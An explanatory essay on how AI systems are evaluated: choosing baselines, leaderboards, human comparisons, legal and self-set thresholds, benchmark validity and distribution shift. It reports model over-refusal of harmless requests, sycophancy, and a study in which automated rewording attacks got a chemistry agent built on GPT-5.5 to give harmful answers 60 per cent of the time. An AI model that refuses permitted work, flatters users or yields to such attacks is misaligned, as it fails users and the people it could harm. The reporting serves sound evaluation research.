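| First replacement | 93% | −2 points | −2 points |
| Second replacement | 91% | −2 points | −4 points |
| Third replacement | 89% | −2 points | −6 points |
| Fourth replacement | 87% | −2 points | −8 points |
| Fifth replacement | 85% | −2 points | −10 points |

Every replacement passes. If 200 emergencies arrive each year, the clinic now misses 30 of them instead of 10, though it never decided to accept that increase. If it had compared each candidate with the original system and kept the same two-point limit, it would have rejected the second replacement.

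The same thing can happen across an industry. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ten companies that each add 1 per cent to the risk in a month, which comes to about 10 per cent in total. If these are ten independent 1 per cent chances of a disaster, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 per cent

Each company could truthfully report that it had added only 1 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep".

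The Forum also sees problems with a fixed baseline. A developer that holds itself to the conditions of 2023 may fall behind others that proceed with weaker safeguards, and threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, likewise argues that a release adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also says that most current evaluations do not systematically compare a model's abilities with those already available.

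*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a stricter view, accepting comparisons with standard tools such as internet searches but not with every other model on the market. Some widely available models lack adequate safeguards, so comparisons with them could let developers justify steadily more dangerous releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most mature safety-critical industries use a stable baseline and judge whether a system meets acceptability criteria set in advance.

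Developers can resolve much of this disagreement by reporting both comparisons. The post-AI figure is right for judging what a single release adds, because withholding a model does little good if people can already download equally capable ones. But it can't show whether the total risk has become too high, so someone also has to keep measuring against a fixed date.

### Competitors and leaderboards

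A ranking can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it cannot show that any product on the list is good enough, because one will come first even if all are poor.

The mathematics of one well-known leaderboard makes this explicit. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types in a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns many such votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale:

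chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64 per cent of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions. A group of excellent models and a group of bad ones could therefore have the same ratings.

The ranking can also be wrong. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Part of this gain is luck. If ten systems, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, took the clinic's 500-letter test and made their mistakes independently, the best would score about 92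 per cent on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* confirmed on the real site that submitting several versions could improve a company's position even if the underlying models were identical.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards based on votes measure how persuasive typical users find the answers to typical questions, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. The evidence of private testing doesn't establish this, because it concerns how companies entered the contest, not how people voted. But the clinic would have little use for the votes anyway, because a voter who is not a rheumatologist cannot tell whether a letter describes giant cell arteritis. Leaderboards that mark answers against a key avoid this problem, but their rankings mean little once the leading systems all score near the maximum.

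Developers also compare themselves with competitors when deciding how well to protect a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues found that six of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 referred to competitors' models in this way: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained a similar provision, and the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since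 July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

One argument for comparing a system against rival models is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if a criminal can use another. Williams and colleagues reply that this is true only if the criminal knows about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing by using the two together. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it, however bad the first one was. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Companies also rarely know enough about a rival's safeguards to tell whether they are weaker.

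### Human performance

It seems reasonable to let a model do a job if it matches the people who do that job now. The value of the comparison depends on which people took the test, how many there were and what conditions they worked under. The same model might beat students who are paid by the question and lose to specialists who have an hour to work, and a developer could describe either result as a comparison with humans.

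Wei, Paskov and colleagues argued in a 2025 review of human baselines that researchers need to run these comparisons more rigorously and report them more fully. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports for 101 benchmarks that test how well models interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and of those, one stated how much time people had and one stated the screen resolution. Without such details, a reader cannot tell whether people did badly because the task was hard or because they had little time or a low-resolution screen.

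*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, sets out what a developer should disclose about its human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any differences between their test and the model's. If the developer calls the participants experts, it should name their field. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

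British breast screening offers an unusually good set of human results. Everyone who reads mammograms for the National Health Service's screening programme has to take a test called PERFORMS, so the comparison group is the people who do the work. In a study published in 2023, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues used the test to assess a commercial algorithm, Lunit Insight MMG. They compared the algorithm's 2022 results with those of 552 people who had read the same cases between 2018 and 2021, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported. The cases covered 240 breasts, 70 of them with cancer.

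The algorithm gives each suspicious area a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the programme calls a woman back for more tests. With a lower threshold, the algorithm finds more cancers but raises more false alarms. Even a small change can affect whether it finds a tumour. It marked one tumour in the study at a threshold of 2.91 but missed it at 3.06.

At the threshold the developer recommended, the algorithm's sensitivity, or recall, was 84 per cent, against an average of 90 per cent for the human readers. Its specificity, the share of cancer-free breasts it correctly classed as clear, was 89 per cent, against 76 per cent for the readers. So it missed more cancers than the readers did but raised fewer than half as many false alarms. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to match the readers' averages, the algorithm's sensitivity was 91 per cent and its specificity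 77 per cent, both close to the readers' own figures. The software was the same throughout, so how cautious it looked compared with people depended on a setting the hospital could change.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds, so it can be calculated without choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen breast with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without cancer. The algorithm's AUC was 0.93 and the readers' was 0.88, a difference that could have arisen by chance. But a screening programme has to run at one threshold, so its staff still have to choose that threshold and test the system there, even if the AUC is good.

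At the developer's threshold, the shortfall in sensitivity was about four of the 70 cancers. This was not statistically significant either, but the researchers said their test sets were too small to show equivalence.

Even these readers were working under test conditions. Nearly three in ten of the breasts had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and the FDA warns that people may read images differently when they realise that abnormal cases are common or know that no patient's care depends on their answer. A trial with real patients would be needed to find out whether the algorithm helps a screening programme find more cancers.

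For software that assists a doctor instead of replacing one, the FDA's guidance also suggests a different comparison, in which the same doctors read the same cases with and without the software, at least four weeks apart so that they don't remember the images. For software that acts as a second reader, the control can be two clinicians reading each image. Both designs use the practice that the software would change as the reference point, which is closer to a hospital's decision than comparing a doctor with a machine.

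### Required values

Sometimes organisations compare a system against a minimum set in advance by the organisation itself, a customer or the law. A system that passes has met the requirement for the quality tested. Whether it is safe depends on how well whoever set the minimum understood the harm that failures would cause.

The European Union's AI Act contains many requirements of this kind but leaves others to set most of the numbers. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions for use to declare that level and the metrics used to measure it, but it sets no minimum accuracy for any system. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in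 Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

No single figure would suit every high-risk system. The Act instead asks the European Commission to work with benchmarking and metrology (measurement science) bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions EU laws on weighing scales and measuring instruments as a precedent. Until such benchmarks exist, a provider largely has to decide for itself what is appropriate and justify that decision. A buyer at least gets a declared figure to check, but figures from providers that choose different metrics may not be comparable.

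The Act also uses benchmarks to classify general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 51, a model with "high-impact capabilities" faces stricter duties, and benchmarks are among the tools for judging whether it has them. Annex XIII lists benchmark results among the criteria the Commission considers. Neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII sets a benchmark score that triggers the stricter duties. The only numerical threshold in Article 51, as the EU adopted it in 2024, is for the amount of computation used to train the model.

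Under the US FDA's guidance, makers of image-marking software have to show that people read images better with the software than without it, in the population it is meant for. This requirement protects patients from software that makes their doctors worse at reading images, but it sets no limit on how many cancers the doctors and the software may miss together.

Developers of advanced models set capability thresholds for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds, which developers usually apply in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer uses a second threshold, for acceptable deployment, to judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. A high score on a dangerous-capability test is therefore a reason for more precautions.

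These thresholds are generally descriptions in words. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI has placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, one level lower, at "High". No test score corresponds exactly to either level, so OpenAI has to judge what its results mean. On one set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In response to the trend, OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach "High".

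In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. This precaution is sensible when a limit is vague and a mistake could be catastrophic, but a buyer would treat a borderline score in the opposite way.

Developers that set their own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 tied levels of capability to the protections each would require, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version, citing benefits and shortcomings in the earlier ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow in practice. That may be right,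 but because the limits can change, readers need to know their date and wording to interpret a company's statement that its model is within them.

NIST's voluntary framework instead sets a requirement for the test conditions. MEASURE 2.3 calls for organisations to demonstrate a system's performance in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and to document how they measured it. The accompanying advice is to measure false positives and false negatives against correct answers from the place of use, and to record how the test differed from that place. The rheumatology clinic, which tested the system on its own recent letters, already follows much of this advice. The current version of the framework, which NIST is revising, has no numerical pass mark.

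## Does the benchmark measure what its name says?

The rheumatology clinic could test for missed emergencies directly, by giving its system letters that described emergencies and counting the ones it missed. Nobody can count "reasoning", "fairness" or "safety" this way, so a benchmark maker has to choose tasks that stand in for them, and a poor choice can produce a precise score for the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, which deals with traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

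### From a harm to a refusal rate

A common measure of a chatbot's safety is its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that it declines. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), for instance, treats a higher rate on harmful requests as a sign of stronger safety, though it also has a second model rate the answers. Its formula is:

refusal rate = responses containing refusal keywords ÷ questions in the benchmark

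Suppose a developer wants to prevent someone from making a poison with a chatbot's help. Getting from that harm to a refusal rate takes several steps, and each step loses information.

The developer starts by turning the harm into a list of requests. HarmBench, a widely used list, has about 400. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 398 of them, of which 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. Each request counts equally, so a model's willingness to reproduce copyrighted text affects the score nearly twice as much as its willingness to help with chemical or biological harm. A list of harmful requests also omits cases where someone asks an innocent question and gets dangerous advice.

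The developer then sends the requests to one version of the system. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, records the two separately. The same model may behave differently inside other software. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-5.5 on its own refused 80 per cent of requests when an automated attack kept rewording them. Inside ChemToolAgent, a chemistry assistant, it refused 6 per cent, and the share of attacks that obtained a harmful answer rose from 2 to 60 per cent.

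Next, someone has to decide which responses count as refusals. Keyword detectors look for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but a response without them may still be harmless. When *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* put harmful requests directly to GPT-6-Luna, the model explicitly refused 46.0 per cent of them and gave a harmful answer to only 2.7 per cent. At least half of its responses were neither. Inside another assistant, DrugAgent, the same model explicitly refused only 8.7 per cent, yet harmful answers fell to 1.3 per cent. DrugAgent looks far less safe than the model alone if judged by refusal rate, although it did not give harmful answers more often.

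A yes-or-no label also misses partial help. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about designing proteins. On the riskiest prompts, nine of the 18 leading models tended to add warnings and then help anyway.

Finally, the developer averages the labels, so every refusal raises the score, including refusals of harmless requests. The prompts in *RefusalBench* come in sets of three that describe the same kind of task for different proteins: an ordinary human one, one from a dangerous germ, and one that is a toxin or comes from a tightly regulated pathogen. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, which rises when a model refuses risky prompts and falls when it refuses benign ones. A model that refused everything would have a refusal rate of 100 per cent and a J of zero. Grok 4.20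 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Using J still means assuming that a model should refuse the riskier prompts more often, although all of them were written as legitimate research tasks.

Reporting each type of failure separately is better. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts responses into refusals, safe help and unsafe help, then reports the rates at which models refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones unsafely. The second rate is closer to the poisoning, though it doesn't show whether the instructions would work. Refusals do matter for safety. In *UniSAFE*, GPT-5 produced fewer harmful results than Gemini 2.5 on every task, and most of GPT-5's harmless results were refusals.

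### Checking the label

One way to check whether a test measures what its name says is to look at its content validity, meaning whether its tasks cover all the important parts of the quality being tested. Multiple-choice medical exams have low content validity as tests of doctor-level expertise because passing exams is a small part of what doctors do (Oxford Internet Institute, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, 2025).

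A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same trait, so a model that does well on one refusal test should do well on another. It has discriminant validity if its results differ from those of tests of other traits. If a refusal test ranked models in the same order as a mathematics exam, it would probably be measuring general ability.

Predictive validity means that a test's scores predict something outside the test, such as how often real users get harmful help. A test can have predictive validity without measuring what its name says. For example, children's shoe sizes predict how well they read, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability.

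Many benchmark makers offer little evidence of any of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The papers came from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and were published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed an initial 46,114 papers to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the quality being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

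About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were testing. Of those definitions, 48 per cent were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely agreed definition. Just 16 per cent of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models. About 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

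These percentages are approximate. One main reviewer assessed each paper, and where two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the quality they want to measure, measure only that quality, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also prepare for contamination (test questions turning up in training data), compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and justify the benchmark's validity.

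It is hard for a benchmark to measure only the intended quality. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, and told them to reply with a single word. But 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that knew the route and followed the instruction would fail them. Of the 53 models, 47 got none of these questions right.

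A similar problem affects WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 1,000 of its questions and scored each refusal as a wrong answer. The model refused 666, so it couldn't score above 33.4 per cent, however much it knew. A developer who took that score as a sign of ignorance would underestimate how dangerous the model could be if someone found a way round its refusals. In both cases, reading the answers marked wrong would reveal the problem, which is why Bean and colleagues recommend error analysis.

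A benchmark can also be good evidence for one claim but weak evidence for a broader one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of the primary-school mathematics problems it contains. They are less comfortable with using it as evidence of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### Do tests with the same name agree?

Desai and colleagues checked convergent and discriminant validity by running their 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by the quality each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four more, including bAbI, because formatting problems distorted the rankings. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models. A correlation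 of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

If the labels are right, benchmarks with the same label should correlate more strongly with one another than with other benchmarks. Among safety benchmarks, correlations within a label were often weak, and many were close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text. Among capability benchmarks, "reasoning" tests correlated well with one another but about as well with "knowledge" tests, so a buyer learns little more from both than from one.

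Scores sometimes depended more on how a test was built than on what it was meant to measure. A benchmark's gender bias scores agreed more closely with its own racial bias scores than with another benchmark's gender bias scores. Desai and colleagues also compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, short answers matched against a key, and free text graded by another model. A shared format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared label such as "reasoning" did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively.

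BBQ is labeled a test of social bias, but its accuracy score may also reflect reasoning ability. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so a better score may just mean that the new model reasons better.

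Two labels, "refusal" and "over-refusal", fit their tests well. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, where the right response is to help. Over-refusal tests were designed to catch a failure that refusal tests could not, and the results suggest that they do.

A test can be useful even if its parts agree only weakly with one another. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not rise and fall together. A safety score may likewise be useful as a total of unrelated behaviours, but it is misleading when someone uses it to judge just one of them.

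Stewart and colleagues looked for such a mixture inside HarmBench. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures. With a single ability, a standard version is:

chance of passing = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If HarmBench measured a single tendency to refuse, one ability per model should be enough to predict results that the researchers had held back.

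A single ability wasn't enough to describe the 81 models in the study. A version with three abilities, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and copyright requests, had a prediction error of 0.258, against 0.322 for the best single-ability version (lower is better). Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore be good at refusing different kinds of requests. A developer worried about poisons would learn more from a model's results on the 56 chemical and biological requests than from its total score.

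HarmBench's score often becomes part of a still broader average. The HELM Safety suite averages it with scores from four other benchmarks. On three of those four, models pass between 92 and 94 per cent of the items on average, so these three benchmarks do little to separate one model from another.

### Do the scores predict anything outside the test?

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested the predictive validity of four popular benchmarks of common sense: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA. They gave 23 models these benchmarks, a revised version of each, and eight outside tasks that should also require common sense. One outside task, False Beliefs, requires a model to track what a character believes, even when the belief is wrong. Another, TRIP, requires it to follow physical changes through a sequence of actions.

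The benchmarks predicted these two tasks fairly well, but predicted the other six less well or less consistently. The top three models on a commonsense benchmark typically included no more than about one of the top three on an outside task, and models moved an average of six places in the ranking. Overall, the benchmarks predicted tasks on their own subject less well than tasks on other subjects.

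Some of the successful predictions may have come from general ability. Gevers and Daelemans therefore also tested the scores for incremental validity, meaning that a score adds information beyond general ability. After they controlled for model size, model family and results on three unrelated tests, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and an outside task remained statistically significant. But the check covered only 23 models, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

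A second check was more favourable to the benchmarks, finding that the commonsense scores contained useful information, but only for some tasks. Gevers and Daelemans predicted the scores of each model family from the other five families, first using only model size and the unrelated tests, then adding the commonsense scores. For TRIP, the share of variation explained rose from 4 to 45 per cent. For False Beliefs, the first predictions were worse than always guessing the average, while the second explained 48 per cent of the variation.

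Removing or rewording faulty questions didn't improve the benchmarks' predictions. Most of the revised versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The clearest difference was for WinoGrande, where the original had a correlation of 0.88 with False Beliefs and the reworded version had 0.35. Correcting a test's answer key is still worthwhile, but it doesn't necessarily make the test better at predicting performance on other tasks.

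All eight outside tasks were also multiple-choice tests, some with only a few dozen questions. The study therefore shows how well some tests predict others, which is easier to measure than how well tests predict results with real users.

### A misleading benchmark as a risk in itself

A hospital that relies on a mislabelled score may choose an unsuitable system. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, therefore apply risk management to the benchmarks themselves. Their method, BenchRisk, lists ways a benchmark could mislead people who use it to make decisions. They compiled 57 of these failure modes, and 196 mitigations for them, from the documentation of 26 benchmarks.

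Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, based on expert judgement, and a likelihood that starts at 1, the worst case:

risk = severity × likelihood

A precaution can reduce the likelihood or the severity of a failure, and the benchmark earns points equal to the risk the precaution removes. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. WinoGrande has no precaution against it, so the risk stays at 0.8 and WinoGrande earns no points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, restricts such runs, and BenchRisk estimates that this cuts the likelihood by 70 per cent. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points.

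BenchRisk groups the points under comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity, and rescales each total to a score from 0 to 100. Every benchmark had significant remaining risk in at least one area. AILuminate had the highest average, 74. BBQ averaged 49, with a zero for longevity. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no precaution against defining a task too broad for them to cover properly, which is a failure of content validity.

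The method works well as a checklist, but a high BenchRisk score doesn't confirm that a benchmark measures what its name says. WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, has the third-highest average score, although Gevers and Daelemans found that commonsense benchmarks predict performance on only a few outside tasks. BBQ scores 66 for correctness, although models' accuracy on it follows their reasoning ability more closely than their bias.

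The scores also depend on opinion. When five of the paper's authors rated BBQ separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. At least one of the authors helped to create AILuminate, the highest-scoring benchmark. The "risk" here is that someone draws a wrong conclusion about a model, so a reliable benchmark could correctly show that a model is dangerous.

### General ability and specific risks

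A benchmark with the wrong label may still be useful if its scores correlate with the ability it is named for. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Where they had complete sets of scores, two underlying numbers for each model explained more than 90 per cent of the variation. The first tracks general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks tend to rise with it. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

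With so much overlap, a few scores can predict many others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used five benchmarks to predict the models' published scores, with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure somewhat understates the error because they chose the five benchmarks using the same data. In a stricter test on 27 models, they used only data from before each model's release, plus five of its own scores, and the median error was 4.83 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the predictions ranked them correctly 92 per cent of the time.

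Wrong labels therefore do limited harm when the goal is to choose a generally capable model. The clinic could shortlist models from a few published scores without worrying much about whether the scores measure "reasoning" or "knowledge".

Some risks grow as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of AI safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and the computing power used in training. But more capable models did worse on measures of weaponisation risk and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. So a developer whose new model is much more capable than its last one has good reason to test it for dangerous knowledge, even if it has improved on most benchmarks labelled "safety".

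General ability is a much poorer guide to whether a model will refuse to share that knowledge. Advanced models in *RefusalBench* refused the same prompts at very different rates. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores mostly from mathematics, coding, knowledge and tool-use tests, and a benchmark called "Safety" was among the five least closely tied to general capability. They also warn that their method faithfully predicts a benchmark's results even when the benchmark is poor. If BBQ accuracy mostly measures reasoning, for example, even a perfect prediction of it reveals little about bias.

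An error of four points hardly matters when drawing up a shortlist, but it can also be too large for a decision about a particular harm. If the clinic's system was predicted to catch 95 per cent of emergencies but caught only 91, it would miss nine in every hundred instead of five. The clinic would have to test the system on letters about emergencies to find this out.

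## What happens when the cases in use differ from the test cases?

The rheumatology clinic tests its system on last year's referral letters to predict how it will handle next year's. But next year's letters may come from different practices, describe different illnesses or arrive on a new form. Any such difference between the test cases and the cases in use is called a distribution shift. It can lower a system's accuracy even if the test was fair and the system hasn't changed. The confidence interval around the test score doesn't account for distribution shift.

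### A new mix of cases

Suppose the system correctly sorts 95 per cent of letters written on a standard referral form, but only 70 per cent of letters that doctors write in their own way. Last year nine letters in ten came on the form. Overall accuracy is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each kind of letter is:

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 per cent

Then the clinic takes on a second group of practices that don't use the form, and the mix becomes half and half:

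0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5 per cent

The system's accuracy on each kind of letter has not changed, but it now missorts 175 letters in every thousand instead of 75. A clinic that had recorded the two accuracies separately could have predicted the increase before the new practices joined, but one that had recorded only the overall accuracy of 92.5 per cent could not.

A new mix can also change which system is better. A rival system that sorts 90 per cent of both kinds of letter correctly would score lower than the clinic's system on last year's letters (90 per cent against 92.5) but higher on the new mix (90 per cent against 82.5). The two would score the same if a fifth of the letters were free-form. If one system were better at both kinds of letter, it would score higher on any mix.

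### Rare conditions and false alarms

A change in how common a condition is (its base rate) has an especially large effect on precision, the share of alarms that are right. Take a system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent each, so that it flags nine in ten people who have a condition and clears nine in ten who don't. For every 1,000 people:

| | Half have the condition | 2 per cent have it |
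|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| People without it | 500 | 980 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Precision | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% | 18 ÷ 116 = 16% |

The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Test designers often add positive cases to measure sensitivity better, but the precision measured on such a test applies only at the test's own base rate.

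The effect was large for one commercial breast-screening model. In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) ran Lunit's INSIGHT DBT, which reads three-dimensional breast scans, on about 163,000 past screening exams from four hospitals in the Emory network in the United States. They found a precision of 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent in the test behind the model's FDA clearance. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, fell only from 0.93 to 0.91.

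Cancer was present in 0.84 per cent of the Emory exams. In the FDA test, the model's precision of 84 per cent and its reported sensitivity (86 per cent) and specificity (84 per cent) imply that about half the exams showed cancer. At Emory, the model flagged 1,002 of 1,368 cancers and raised about 11,500 false alarms, so its precision was about 8 per cent. With the sensitivity and specificity from the FDA test, its precision at Emory would have been about 4 per cent. Its specificity there was higher than in the test, at 93 per cent, so the rarity of cancer more than accounts for the drop in precision.

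A precision of 8 per cent is also less alarming when compared with that of the hospitals' radiologists, which was about 7 per cent. They had marked about 20,700 of the same exams as needing follow-up to find those 1,368 cancers. The comparison favours the radiologists in one respect, because the study counted as positive only the cancers they had caught at screening.

The fall in sensitivity from 86 to 73 per cent needs a separate explanation, because the base rate does not affect the share of cancers that a model catches. The model caught 83 per cent of invasive cancers but only 55 per cent of non-invasive ones. Non-invasive cancers made up a third of the cancers at Emory, compared with 22 per cent of those in the model's training data. If the mix at Emory had matched the training data, the model's sensitivity there would have been about 77 per cent. The model was also weaker on scans with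 calcifications, small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, with an AUC of 0.80. Brown-Mulry and colleagues found no significant differences by race, ethnicity or age. Nearly all the scans came from one manufacturer's machines. Lunit helped fund the study and employed three of its authors.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a medical model doing worse in use than its developer reported is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors need to treat it quickly but often cannot be sure that a patient has it. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018 to alert doctors to possible cases. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record, and it sends a warning if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has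 chosen.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan and his colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7 per cent). The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that random scores would produce.

With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases (1,709), yet it sent alerts in 18 per cent of all stays (6,971). Only 12 per cent of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The patients an alert could most obviously have helped were those with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 of them, or 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

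The two tests also used different reference standards, so differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's data may not explain the whole gap in results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently.

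A model's measured accuracy can depend greatly on when its predictions are counted. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that in a later study the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87 per cent of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62 per cent when they used only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions. For example, an order for antibiotics is a good sign that a patient has sepsis, but the doctor who placed it doesn't need the alert.

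In a separate comparison of hospitals, the Epic sepsis model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

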